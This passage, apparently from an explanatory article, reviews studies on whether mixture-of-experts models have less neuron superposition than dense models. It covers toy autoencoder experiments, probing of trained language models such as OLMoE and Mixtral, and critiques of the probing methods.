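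How much computation the extra neurons add depends on the hardware. A chip that doesn't skip zero weights does about twice as much computation after each neuron is split in two. The layer also has twice as many activations to store. Kong and colleagues argue that moving nonzero weights in and out of memory is often the main bottleneck, but say that actual speedups depend on software and chips that handle sparse weights well. They tested small networks that deliberately had too few neurons, and did not test transformers.

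### The mixture-of-experts prediction

Mixture-of-experts models spread their parameters over more units without running all of them on each input. At some layers, a small network called the router sends each input to a few of many separate subnetworks, called experts. The total number of parameters can therefore grow much faster than the compute per input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because sharing neurons saves no arithmetic if a network can skip the inactive ones. But a router can skip only whole experts, not individual neurons, so the argument fits these models only approximately.

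#### A toy test with two budgets

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction with versions of the ReLU autoencoder. The dense model had 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. The mixture models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used four or five of them on each input. Apart from the router, all the models had the same total number of parameters.

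The dense model represented more features per dimension than the mixture models, which stayed close to one feature per dimension. Superposition fell as the number of experts rose, as predicted. But the dense model also had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by a reported difference of roughly 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed with more experts but never closed. According to the abstract, mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but the comparison at equal total parameters doesn't support the claim about performance.

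The comparison changes if the number of parameters active on each input is held fixed. In smaller models with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the size of the active expert constant and added more experts. The loss fell on average, and the features generally had less superposition, although results varied more between settings. In this sense, cleaner features can come without a loss of performance. The model needs more memory to hold the extra experts, but each input still uses only one.

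The paper uses "monosemantic" to describe features with little overlap, not single neurons with one meaning. Even by this looser standard, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically in one experiment with ordinary random starting weights. Starting the router with particular features assigned to each expert reduced this to 335.

#### Trained language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied the test to 12 trained language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, using 1 to 64 neurons. As in the earlier study of Pythia, a probe that scores well using one neuron suggests that the concept has its own neuron.

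Single neurons in the experts usually did better than single neurons in dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and often did nearly as well as larger groups of neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture model with 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size, so extra parameters don't explain that result. Models that used a smaller share of their experts generally had cleaner neurons. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

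However, the test favours mixture models, partly because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. A neuron that would respond to two unrelated concepts may look clean because the router sends only one of them to its expert. This makes the model easier to understand in use, since the expert never processes tokens for the other concept, but it doesn't show that the neuron's own weights are more selective.

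They also tested every expert in every layer and kept the best score for each concept. A mixture model offers more chances to find a high score, and the tests are smaller because each expert receives only part of the data. With 5,000 tokens per concept and a quarter held back for testing, an average expert would have about 75 test tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 310 in Mixtral. Scores from smaller tests vary more, so choosing the best one could produce some of the trend with sparser routing.

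The routing can also leave an expert with unequal numbers of examples with and without the concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always predicts its presence gets an F1 score of 0.95. A fairer comparison would rebalance the examples for each expert and apply a similar filter to the dense model.

Herbst and colleagues compared how readable the models were, but didn't measure whether greater readability reduced performance. The models also differ in how their developers trained them, so one can't attribute a difference in performance between two of them to cleaner neurons. Developers choose mixtures because they perform well for the compute used on each token, which at least suggests that any gain in readability doesn't greatly reduce performance under that budget. Measuring the effect would require training dense and mixture models on the same data and comparing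 their loss and their neurons twice, once with equal total parameters and once with equal compute per token.
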